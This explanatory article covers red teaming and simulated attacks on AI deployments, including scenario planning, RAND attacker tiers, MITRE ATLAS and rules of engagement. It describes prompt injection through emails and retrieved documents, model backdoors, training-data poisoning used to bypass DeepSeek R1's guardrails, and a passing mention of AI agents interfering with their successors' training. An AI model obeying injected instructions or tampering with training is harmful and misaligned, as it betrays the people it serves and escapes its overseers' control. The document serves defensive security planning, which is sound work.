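# Simulated attacks on AI deployments: testing for misconfiguration, data theft and model tampering

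## What an adversarial simulation of an AI system is

An adversarial simulation of an AI system is an authorised exercise in which testers pursue a realistic attacker's goal against the system from a stated starting point. The red team, made up of people or software agents, plays the attacker, and the blue team defends the system, detects the attack and responds to it. The target is an AI deployment, meaning a model together with its instructions, data stores, tools, accounts and hosting. The practice comes from computer security, where red teams have attacked ordinary networks at their owners' request for decades. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI red team Microsoft set up in 2018 ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

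### The Azure exercise of 2020

In 2020 Microsoft's AI Red Team attacked an internal service of Azure, the company's cloud platform, intending to disrupt the service. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacker goals, techniques and cases involving AI systems, lists eight steps in the attack. The team first gathered information about the machine-learning model behind the service. It entered the network with a valid account, found the model file and the training data it needed, and copied both out by conventional means. It then used its copy offline to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gives a wrong output. After that, the team reached the live model through an exposed API (an interface through which programs send requests), submitted the examples to check that they also worked on the production system, and replayed them to achieve its goal.

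The first four steps would suit almost any intrusion. The team first used machine learning as a method of attack in the fifth, and the copied model made that step much easier because the team could try inputs as often as it liked without sending anything to the real service. The record is brief and omits what the service did, how much disruption followed and whether any defender noticed.

Anderson (2021), in the conference talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew lessons from a similar machine-learning red team exercise at Microsoft. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, the testers started with working credentials, found that anyone could read the training data and parts of the data-collection process, and used what they read to build a rough substitute for the model. This may be the same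 operation as the one in ATLAS, but ATLAS does not link the two, and in its record the team took the model itself. Permissions decided the outcome in both accounts, and Anderson concluded that access control and permissions remain the most significant safeguard for machine-learning systems.

### The parts of a deployment and what an attacker wants from them

The Azure record mentions a model, its training data, an account and an API. Deployments built on large language models have more parts. In guidance added to ATLAS in July 2026, MITRE advises red teams to consider the whole system, including agents with their memory and tools, retrieval systems, identities and permissions, software dependencies, infrastructure and the human workflows around them.

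The weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are central to an AI system. Anyone who copies them can run or study the model out of the owner's sight. An attacker may also want to change them. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only under a chosen condition, so ordinary use gives little sign of it. ATLAS records a 2021 demonstration by Yuanchun Li and colleagues, who identified 54 Android apps from the Google Play store whose built-in models were open to such an attack, including apps that recognise cash and authenticate faces. A chosen visual sign in front of the phone's camera would make the altered model return whatever output the attacker had picked. A real attacker would still have had to get the altered app onto victims' phones.

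Training data matters to an attacker because it may contain personal or commercially valuable records and because it shapes the model. In data poisoning, an attacker places material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

Two further parts are text that the model reads while it is running. The system prompt is the standing instructions an operator gives the model before any user speaks to it, such as which topics to avoid and which tools to use. The retrieval store is the collection of documents the model searches when it answers, such as a company's internal manuals or a customer's case file. An attacker may want to read either one. Adding a document to the retrieval store can be just as useful, because the model will read that too.

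This opens the way to prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. It can happen because, as Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026) explain in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, the operator's instructions, the user's messages, retrieved documents and tool output often reach the model in one shared context, all in natural language. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer with no access to the assistant or the user's account sends the user a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it and places a malicious link in its summary. Developers have tried to restore the boundary between trusted and untrusted text by training models to rank instructions by source or by separating the two kinds of text structurally, but Allahbakhsh and colleagues judge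 the boundary still fragile and hard to validate over tasks with many steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output.

The damage then depends on the model's tools and accounts. A model that can only write text may mislead someone. One that can also send email, run code or change records lets an attacker do those things without having to steal a password. According to ATLAS, AI agents often hold more permissions than standard user accounts. The older security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority is "confused deputy".

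The last targets are the servers, cloud storage and software libraries that the rest of the system runs on, which attract attackers for the same reasons as in any other system. Microsoft's team found a flaw of this kind in an AI video-processing application. The application relied on an outdated component, which an attacker could exploit with a specially made video file to reach internal resources. No change to the model would have fixed the flaw, so the product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

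### Three objectives and an open door

Security engineers usually classify harm by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that information stays with those entitled to it, integrity means that data and behaviour stay as the owner intended, and availability means that the system keeps working. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that this scheme still applies to AI, but with different things at risk: weights, training data and training methods can leak, and training or everyday operation can break down. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses nearly the same division. According to the summary on the OECD's policy site, it groups attackers' goals into violations of availability, integrity and privacy.

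Simulated attacks on AI deployments commonly have one of three goals: to find misconfigurations, to steal data, or to tamper with the model or its instructions. Stealing data, such as customer records, a system prompt or the model's weights, breaches confidentiality, and tampering breaches integrity. A misconfiguration is a setting, such as a missing login requirement, that leaves a system open to attack even though its code may work as designed. It breaches neither confidentiality nor integrity until someone exploits it.

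In 2020, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI had a password-protected source code repository, but a misconfiguration let anyone register an account. An outside researcher found production credentials in the repository, along with keys to cloud storage holding about 70,000 video samples. This was a loss of confidentiality. According to MITRE's entry on the incident, an attacker with access to the training data could also have caused the deployed model to misclassify, which would have been a loss of integrity. The entry does not report that anyone did this. One small misconfiguration exposed Clearview to two different harms, and the company would have learned little about either from a report that listed only the wrong setting.

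Real operations can fall under more than one of these categories. In the Azure exercise, the stated aim was disruption (availability), but the team achieved it by copying a model (confidentiality) and feeding it misleading inputs, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues, following earlier work, class as an attack on integrity. AVID's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the case under software vulnerability, information leak and adversarial example. An objective is therefore best read as the point at which the red team has succeeded, rather than as a guide to everything the team will do to get there.

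### How it differs from a scan, a penetration test, a tabletop and a benchmark

A vulnerability scan is the most automated of the related tests. Software does nearly all the work, though people sometimes check for false alarms. NIST's *Vulnerability Scanning* entry defines it as a technique for identifying the machines on a network, their attributes and associated weaknesses. A scan of the Azure service might well have found the exposed API. It would probably not have flagged the valid account, because the system is supposed to admit authorised users.

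NIST's definitions of *penetration testing* describe assessors who work under set constraints and try to defeat a system's security features, often by combining several weaknesses to gain more access than any one of them would give. This closely resembles adversarial simulation, and both salespeople and engineers use the terms loosely. According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the difference is that a red team imitates the methods of a specific attacker or type of attacker to learn how the organisation would withstand them. NIST defines a *red team exercise* more broadly, as a simulated attack on an organisation's missions or business processes that assesses the security capabilities of both the organisation and its systems. The exercise therefore also tests the people who should notice an intrusion.

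AI has made it harder to distinguish penetration testing from adversarial simulation. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that a tester has penetrated an AI system once they induce behaviour that defeats its purpose, even if every server and password remains intact. In their example, an attacker plants instructions in material that an assistant for sorting security alerts will later retrieve. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, and no human analyst sees it. This system would pass a test that looked only for break-ins. To avoid counting every model error as a penetration, the proposal requires a feasible route for the attacker, explicit assumptions about who the attacker is, an observable behaviour, and a purpose that the behaviour defeats. The same conditions would suit an adversarial simulation, which adds a chosen attacker and, in some exercises, defenders.

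In a tabletop exercise, as NIST's *tabletop materials* describe it, staff with roles in an emergency plan meet in a room, a facilitator presents a scenario, and they discuss what each of them would do. The exercise can show that two departments each expected the other to shut down a compromised model, but not whether the attack would have worked, because nobody carries one out.

Red teaming is most often confused with benchmarking, which scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions or tasks. Everyone can run the same set, so benchmarks make it easy to compare models. But they measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that no single set can assess safety in every setting where people use a model. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records. Red teaming takes far more human effort,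 but it can adapt to the details of one deployment and find failures that nobody had thought to put in a test set.

Automation has narrowed this gap. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes a typical automated setup in which one model generates attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges the results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that such methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking. If the target is a bare model and the output is a percentage of bad answers, the exercise is much closer to a benchmark than to what Microsoft did to Azure. The setup could still form part of a simulation if the target were a deployment and success meant a real consequence, such as the theft of a record. Allahbakhsh and colleagues sensibly treat one surprising output as weak evidence until the tester connects it to an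 attacker's route and an operational effect.

### AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and that the two kinds of team should merge. Their first reason is that intruders attack the weakest part of a system, and most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. The defining feature of red teaming is imitating the adversary, and a team that tests only the model or only the software no longer does so.

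Their second reason is that extending cyber red teams' existing practices and tools to AI would take fewer resources than building new ones. Cyber red teams already have rules of engagement that define what testers may touch, methods for describing a likely attacker, procedures for disclosing flaws to those affected, and well-maintained tools. AI red teams mostly lack these. Cyber red teaming has also adapted to new technology before, including the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

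Sinha and colleagues argue that cyber teams also need AI specialists, because AI systems have peculiar flaws. Models fail in rare situations that are hard to predict, and often even their makers don't know why. Many of the flaws have no known fix. For example, researchers have studied adversarial examples in image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Sinha and colleagues note that computer security already deals with similar problems. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so engineers block known attacks and add layers of defence.

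A review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams provides evidence of the present divide between the two fields. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported a preparatory agreement with the host, scanning or vulnerability analysis, which are normal stages of cyber red teaming. This supports the common criticism that AI red teaming focuses too narrowly on models, though the review covers only published research, and practice inside companies may differ. Microsoft's team was already combining the two kinds of work on Azure in 2020. Security firms now sell the combination too. CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services*, for example, include penetration tests of language-model applications, emulation of particular adversaries, and exercises with a red and a blue team.

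Opponents argue that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them, and they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as ordinary software, even if the systems themselves are fundamentally different. They add that secure parts can be unsafe in combination and that careful controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts, so testing has to cover the whole system.

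The reply is convincing for failures that involve an attacker but weaker for those that don't, which make up a good share of what AI red teams examine. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users, including people in distress who ask a chatbot for advice. A cyber team's experience with intruders is little help in judging the answers such people receive, and Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in psychologists for that kind of work. The case for a joint team is strong when someone is trying to steal the weights or make the model misbehave. In the Azure exercise, a machine learning specialist alone might never have reached the model file, and an ordinary intruder might not have known what to do with it.

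## Choosing the attacker and writing the scenario

Before a red team attacks, its planners write a scenario that specifies the attacker, the attacker's starting access, the target, the condition for success and the limits of the exercise. The result means little without the scenario. For example, if a red team obtains a company's salary records, the company needs to know whether the team began as a stranger on the internet or as an administrator with access to most of the network.

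The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released in October by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping (finding the points where an attacker could reach the system), exploitation, persistence (keeping access), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, teams use the planning phase to define objectives, assemble the right mix of skills and set rules of engagement. During reconnaissance they gather information about the target's design and defences, such as which family of models it runs on. The red-teaming guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, starts planning a little earlier, with the decision to launch a red team. It treats exercises before and after a system's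 release separately.

### Working back from the harm

Microsoft's AI Red Team describes its operations using five components. As Bullwinkel and colleagues define them, the System is the model or application under test, and the Actor is the person the team imitates. The tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the stages of the attack, the methods used at each stage, and the steps needed to reproduce it. The Weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the Impact is the result, such as stolen data. In the earlier example of the email-summarising assistant, the Actor is the scammer, the Weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data, and the Impact depends on where the malicious link leads.

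The Impact comes last in this scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise planners to choose it first and then work backwards to the routes an attacker could take. They have found that planning this way makes findings more likely to matter outside the test. To predict the impact, they consider what the system can do and where people use it. Knowing the system's capabilities also helps planners avoid pointless tests. For instance, an attacker might hide instructions in an unusual text encoding, which large models can often decode but a small model may not.

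Northmoor Freight, an invented haulage company, has a chatbot that answers employees' questions about pay, leave and company policy. The chatbot searches a retrieval store of personnel documents and runs on a model that Northmoor rents from a supplier. The planners begin by listing what someone might want to steal or alter. The list includes salary figures, sickness records and disciplinary letters. It also includes the policy documents, since someone who changed one could make the chatbot give false answers to the whole staff. The planners leave out the model's weights because Northmoor doesn't hold them.

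Next the planners consider who would want each item. A colleague might be curious about salaries, a former employee might want evidence for a legal dispute, and a criminal might want enough personal details to impersonate someone. The colleague already has a login and can talk to the chatbot, but the criminal has to get into the company's systems first. A red team playing the criminal may therefore spend the whole exercise on the login page and learn nothing about the chatbot. Playing the colleague tests whether the chatbot enforces the permissions on each document, but it reveals little about Northmoor's defences against outsiders.

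An observer must be able to check the condition for success. "The chatbot leaks confidential data" is a poor condition, partly because language models sometimes make things up. A chatbot that names a colleague's salary may have read it in a file or invented a plausible figure. The planners can rule out invention by placing a fictional personnel record in the store, with a reference number nobody could guess, and asking the red team to produce the number.

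Finally, they decide when to stop. Reaching the goal and running out of time are the obvious cases. The team should also stop if it comes across real personal data, if it disrupts the service for other people, or if someone discovers a genuine intruder and can't tell the two apart. A finished planning sheet might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Northmoor's staff chatbot: rented model, system prompt, retrieval store of personnel documents, company login |
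| What is at stake | Individual salary and disciplinary records |
| Harm | An employee learns a colleague's confidential details |
| Attacker | A current employee with a grievance, ordinary computer skills and no accomplices |
| Starting access | One ordinary staff account with no managerial rights |
| Success | The team produces the reference number from a fictional record that the account has no permission to read |
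| Partial result | The chatbot confirms that the record exists but reveals nothing in it |
| Out of bounds | Other employees' accounts, the supplier's systems, real personnel records |
| Limits | Ten working days and 500 messages to the chatbot |
| Stop at once if | Real personal data appears, the chatbot fails for other staff, or the security team finds a real intruder |
| Who knows | The heads of personnel and security, and the leader of the exercise |
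| Records | All messages, replies and retrieved documents, with times |

The sheet has no attack steps, because finding a route is the red team's job. It covers only one attacker and one target. Changing either one, such as by using an outside attacker or making the target a policy document to alter, would require a new sheet, and Northmoor could not directly compare the results with those of this exercise. The limit on messages also affects the result, since a real employee with a grievance might keep trying for months.

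### How capable an attacker to imitate

The Northmoor sheet describes its attacker in a few words, which is enough for a small exercise. Developers of large models need a more exact description. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a common language for describing the attackers they are worried about. Developers can then design each evaluation around those attackers, so that the results reflect the risk they pose.

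RAND, a US research organisation, divided attackers into five tiers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The tiers describe the resources behind a single operation. The same criminal group can therefore appear in tier 3 when it pursues one target for months and in tier 2 when it makes a quick, low-priority attempt. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report about protecting the know-how behind AI models, kept the definitions unchanged:

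| Tier | People and time | Budget, up to | What they have at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal equipment for attacks, but no access |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, but no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
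| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND's researchers asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible 38 ways of stealing model weights would be for each tier of attacker. The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only commonplace security. Eight methods look infeasible for the three lower tiers but feasible for at least one of the upper two. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. On methods specific to AI, most of them agreed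 mainly that any estimate was uncertain.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for algorithmic know-how, with a list of 44 methods. Their experts judged several methods feasible even for tier 1, including social engineering (tricking staff) and the use of exposed credentials, misconfigurations and compromised software components. These attacks work mostly because the defender has made a mistake. An organisation with such weaknesses would learn little from paying a team to imitate a foreign intelligence service, since an amateur could get in. It makes more sense to start with a low tier and move up once the red team begins to fail. RAND similarly recommends putting mature controls in place at one level of security before investing in the next.

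Few red teams could match the resources of attackers in the upper tiers. A company can make up part of the difference by giving its testers, on the first day, what a richer attacker would spend months acquiring. RAND's recommendations for red teams follow this logic. For systems that should withstand tier 2, RAND recommends external reviews. For tier 3, it recommends an elite, well-funded outside team that has access to the design and code and also tests what an insider could do. For tier 4, the testers should have experience dealing with intelligence agencies and should repeatedly try to steal the model weights. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build a system to withstand tier 5.

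RAND put insiders in the same middle tier as criminal syndicates because defending against either requires a similar investment, but the two have little in common from a red team's point of view. Northmoor's aggrieved employee would count as tier 3 because of the staff account, despite having an amateur's skills. RAND acknowledges that it reduced several factors to one scale to allow rough comparisons.

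Other schemes separate the factors. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes one vocabulary with twelve types of attacker, such as criminal, hacker and terrorist, and a separate scale of sophistication from "none" to "strategic". Another scheme rates individuals and groups separately on skills that include AI research, customising models and biology. A planning sheet should have separate fields for skill and starting access, because the red team can infer little about either from the type of attacker alone.

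### Attackers who want to alter a model

RAND's 2024 list covers theft, so it leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider who would tamper with a frontier model, one of the most advanced general-purpose models. They judge nation states the most likely because they have strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging important technology. However, a state that gets caught risks sanctions or retaliation. Insiders and terrorist organisations come next, though terrorists' limited skills would probably confine them to crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne also include AI agents that have developed their own goals and might interfere with their successors' training, but they think current models probably lack the ability.

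The access that a scenario must give the attacker depends on which stage of training they target. Developers collect much of the data for the first stage from the public internet, so an outsider can plant material there but can't control whether the developer's filters will remove it. The later stages mostly use private data, which an attacker usually needs inside access to reach. An insider can also study the filters and design material to get past them.

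Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list because tampering with a frontier model is difficult and pays worse than ransomware or theft. This seems right for frontier models but less so for ordinary business systems, where someone who altered the bank details in a payment assistant's documents could profit directly.

Banerjee and Aarne's one real-world example of tampering also involves an attacker who belongs to none of their four groups. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later allowed users to bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne take the case as a sign that a coordinated campaign could do much more. They recommend that the US government organise exercises in which intelligence agencies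 test the security of AI infrastructure while private specialists try to poison frontier models.

### Finding methods in ATLAS

Once the planners have chosen an attacker and a goal, they can use MITRE's ATLAS to check which methods are realistic. The July 2026 release lists 16 tactics, or aims an attacker may have at some stage. In order, they are reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, AI model access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, AI attack staging, command and control, exfiltration and impact.

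Fourteen of these have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, AI model access and AI attack staging, are specific to AI. Model access ranges from using a product that contains a model to knowing the model's internals completely. Attack staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on. The attacker can do some of this offline, where the defender can't detect it.

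Under each tactic, ATLAS lists techniques, which are ways of achieving that tactic's aim. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques, and a technique can serve more than one tactic. Case studies show how attackers or testers combined techniques, and MITRE records each case as either an incident or, like the Azure operation, an exercise.

The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a guide from the security training company EC-Council, reports 170 techniques, apparently including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies as of August 2026. MITRE also reclassifies entries. Microsoft's red team filed a prompt injection against an image-reading model under defence evasion, but the July 2026 release puts prompt injection under execution. Anyone citing ATLAS in a scenario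 should therefore state which release they used.

Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity label. "Feasible" means researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked against a realistic system in a red-team exercise or similar demonstration. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. Planners who want to imitate a low-budget criminal could reasonably start with Realized techniques and save Feasible ones for scenarios with stronger attackers.

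The labels need some care because they depend on which events have reached the catalogue. MITRE rates acquiring an organisation's public AI files as Realized, but reading its technical blogs to learn how it uses AI as only Feasible. Some attacker has very likely read a target's blog, but few victims would find out, and fewer still would report it. A broad technique may also have a higher label than its sub-techniques. Acquiring public AI files is Realized, while its sub-technique of acquiring public datasets is only Demonstrated.

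### What attackers do in practice

The public evidence on real attackers is patchy, but much of it suggests they use simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 phishing pages that seemed to have evaded a machine-learning detector on purpose. The phishers had cropped images, masked parts of them or stretched company logos. They relied on their knowledge of phishing, whereas most academic research on fooling models concerns much more sophisticated attacks.

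Ordinary security failures, including compromised software packages, also give attackers a way into AI systems. Exposed credentials and misconfigurations, which RAND's experts considered feasible for amateurs to exploit, played a part in the Clearview case. In the ShadowRay campaign, attackers took over servers for AI workloads that their owners had left open to the internet. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply chain attacks highly for all five tiers, because most AI developers depend on open-source components that almost anyone can try to imitate or corrupt. Compromising hardware is much harder for the lower tiers because it takes physical access or connections with manufacturers.

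It is harder to judge how often attackers use prompt injection. It kept first place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. According to Cyber Security News, the project team drew on 7,714 incidents from vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. But the incidents determined only about a quarter of the ranking, and practitioners' votes determined the rest. There are fewer clear public examples of attackers exploiting prompt injection than its rank suggests. It remains at the top because every point where a model reads untrusted text needs defending. The incident total is also a poor guide to how often attackers strike, since such databases include flaws that nobody has exploited and harms, such as misinformation, that need no attacker.

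*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes some newer cases, which involve OpenClaw, an AI agent that makes decisions and completes tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE's team mapped each incident to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. Chokepoints are good subjects for a scenario because defending one can stop several attacks at once.

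Attackers also use AI as a tool, which matters for the choice of attacker even when the target has no AI in it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the campaigns that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October. RAND defined its tiers by the number of people and the amount of money behind an operation, but Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to give moderately skilled attackers abilities that once required a state's resources. If they are right, a scenario for a tier 2 attacker in 2026 should let the attacker do more than a single capable person could have done in 2024.

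The evidence suggests that most plans should put exposed credentials, open servers and weak software components first. They should also include prompt injection wherever a system reads outside text, even though well-documented attacks are less common. Deliberate poisoning of a major model appears to be rare, and Pliny's experiment is the main public example. These judgements apply best to the lower tiers. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so planners can infer little about what a state can do from a method's absence from the public record.

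### Microsoft's eight lessons

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from their team's operations. Several of them bear directly on how to write a scenario.

1. Understand what the system can do and where people use it. The advice to begin with the impact comes from this lesson.
2. Simple attacks often work. Researchers often attack models by computing gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. This is expensive and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Microsoft's testers often did as well with handwritten prompts, especially when they combined weaknesses in different parts of a system. In one operation they went from prompt injection to running code and then to private user data.
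3. Red teaming differs from benchmarking. One unfamiliar harm that the team explored was automated fraud: it connected a language model to speech software to see whether the model could run a telephone scam. In that scenario the model was the attacker's tool and members of the public were the targets.
4. Automation allows a team to cover more ground. Microsoft built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that generates attacks and scores the replies. Models can respond differently to the same input, so repeated automated attempts also help the team estimate how often a failure will occur.
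5. People remain essential. Models can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but they are less reliable judges in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team called in experts.
6. Harmful content is common but hard to measure. Testers may find one prompt that produces it without knowing why it worked or how likely similar prompts are to succeed, and people may disagree about whether the reply was harmful at all. This makes a clear success condition harder to write than it is for the theft of a file.
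7. Language models make old security risks worse and add new ones. Weiss and colleagues worked out the content of encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the pieces in which the text arrived. The model itself had no flaw, and only a safer way of transmitting the data could solve the problem.
8. The work is never complete. Any system will fall to an attacker with enough resources, so the aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

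The last lesson fits well with RAND's tiers, which include rough estimates of what attacks cost. A company that can estimate what its data would be worth to a thief can also estimate which tiers of attacker would find the theft worthwhile. This estimate is imperfect, because a state that already has the tools and staff can mount one more operation for much less than the full cost of developing them. Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend several rounds of testing and repair, because a fix can introduce new weaknesses. Microsoft used this approach for its Phi-3 language models.

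### MITRE's software for acting out scenarios

With only a written scenario, the red team has to carry out the attack by hand. MITRE has been trying to automate part of that work through Caldera, its platform for imitating chosen attackers on a network. In early 2023 it released two additions to Caldera, Arsenal and Almanac, for testing systems that use AI. It developed Arsenal with Microsoft, whose Counterfit tool lets researchers try a range of attacks on machine-learning models.

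MITRE's *Arsenal* page lists abilities for June 2023 that include discovering network services and graphics processors, finding model files, and gaining access to a running model through its API. MITRE's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* says that all of Arsenal's simulated attackers combine ordinary techniques from ATT&CK with AI techniques from ATLAS, because AI systems rarely run in isolation and real attackers use both. The Azure exercise followed a similar pattern. Arsenal's abilities suit the image classifiers of the time better than present-day chatbots and agents, and development seems to have stopped early. In November 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to Arsenal's code as August 2023.

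MITRE's newer work comes from Secure AI, a project that its Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024. Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens were among the 16 participants in the phase that ended in April 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. The project also added a filter for the maturity labels and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

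The project produced guidance on emulating attacks and a first set of scenarios, including prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The team wrote the supporting code for Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from written instructions, so testers can switch models without rebuilding everything. This could help Northmoor, whose supplier may replace the rented model at any time. When Cunningham and Dotter wrote in May 2026, MITRE had not yet published the code or connected it to Caldera, but it planned to do both as the project continued.

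## Building the target and keeping the exercise inside it

Once a scenario names a target, the planners must decide whether the red team will attack the live system, a replica of it, or an invented company in a test range, which is a closed mock-up of a network built for testing attacks. Moving away from the live system reduces the harm a mistake can do, provided the range really is closed, but the owner also learns less about the system people use.

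### Live system, replica or range

Microsoft's Azure exercise reached a production service, and the later test of Lilli, McKinsey's internal chatbot, also ran on the live system. Only the live system has every setting that staff have changed by hand, every forgotten account, and the defenders working their normal shifts. If someone in Northmoor's personnel department saved a disciplinary letter in a folder open to all staff, a red team could find it through the live chatbot and probably nowhere else. But the team might also read a real sickness record, slow the chatbot down for everyone, or leave behind a false document that the chatbot keeps quoting. The danger is greater in a real training run, where tampering could affect every later copy of the model.

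To build a replica, Northmoor could rent the same model, copy the system prompt and access rules, and fill the retrieval store with invented personnel files. The red team could then corrupt documents, overload the service and start again after each repair. However, a replica contains only what its builders knew to copy. If they set the permissions from the official plan instead of exporting the real ones, the replica won't have the open folder and the red team won't find it. The copy also goes out of date as staff change the original. An attack on the replica can even reach the live system if the copied settings include a working password or both systems share a login service.

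A range with an invented company is better for learning about an attacker than about Northmoor. Testers can set several AI agents the same task on the same network, rebuild it after every run, and let the agents do damage that no owner would accept on a live system. The results are harder to apply to a real company because somebody designed the network to have a way in, and it usually has no employees who might notice an intruder or fall for a trick.

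Internet access makes a range more realistic, because real attackers download tools and look up information online. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, argues that some scenarios lose their purpose without internet access. But access also makes the range more dangerous, because an agent can then reach many targets besides the invented company.

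### Rules of engagement

Written rules of engagement start with permission, because attacking a system without it is usually a crime. Someone entitled to act for each system's owner has to sign a document stating who may test what, by which methods and between which dates. Northmoor's directors can sign for the company's own accounts and documents but not for the supplier's servers, which is one reason the planning sheet puts those servers out of bounds.

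The rules should name targets by exact network address, account or document, and forbid everything else. A company's name is too vague, since several organisations may share it. A human tester who finds an unlisted machine can call and ask, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone reads its output. The network should therefore block whatever the rules forbid, and the agent's instructions should state the same limits.

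Planted data, such as the fictional personnel record on Northmoor's sheet, also lets the team avoid opening real files. This is especially useful with a rented model, because any document the chatbot retrieves passes through the supplier's servers and may stay in its logs.

The people named in the rules also need a way to end the exercise at once. A code word and a phone number may be enough for human testers, but the stop signal for an AI agent should cut its network connection and cancel its passwords. The agent may misread or ignore a message telling it to stop.

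The team should log every message, command and reply with the time, and keep the log where the red team can't edit it. Defenders can then tell the exercise from a real intrusion, and the team can work out what it has to restore. Even after the team deletes a false document from its folder, the text may survive in the search index, in an agent's saved memory, or in chat logs that someone later uses for training. If the team altered the model, the owner should restore a copy saved before the exercise.

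### What a public disclosure programme permits

Many organisations publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report security flaws. Some also pay for reports, which is known as a bug bounty. A policy authorises testing only if its text permits it. Some policies just give an address for reports, which doesn't give outsiders permission to look for flaws.

A policy that does permit testing typically lists the systems it covers and promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith. Common rules forbid disrupting the service, tricking staff, and looking at more data than the tester needs to prove that a flaw exists. These rules would exclude much of an adversarial simulation. If Northmoor had such a policy, a stranger might be free to report that the chatbot's login page accepts an empty password, but could not go on to collect salary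 records or keep a hidden account for a month to see whether anyone noticed.

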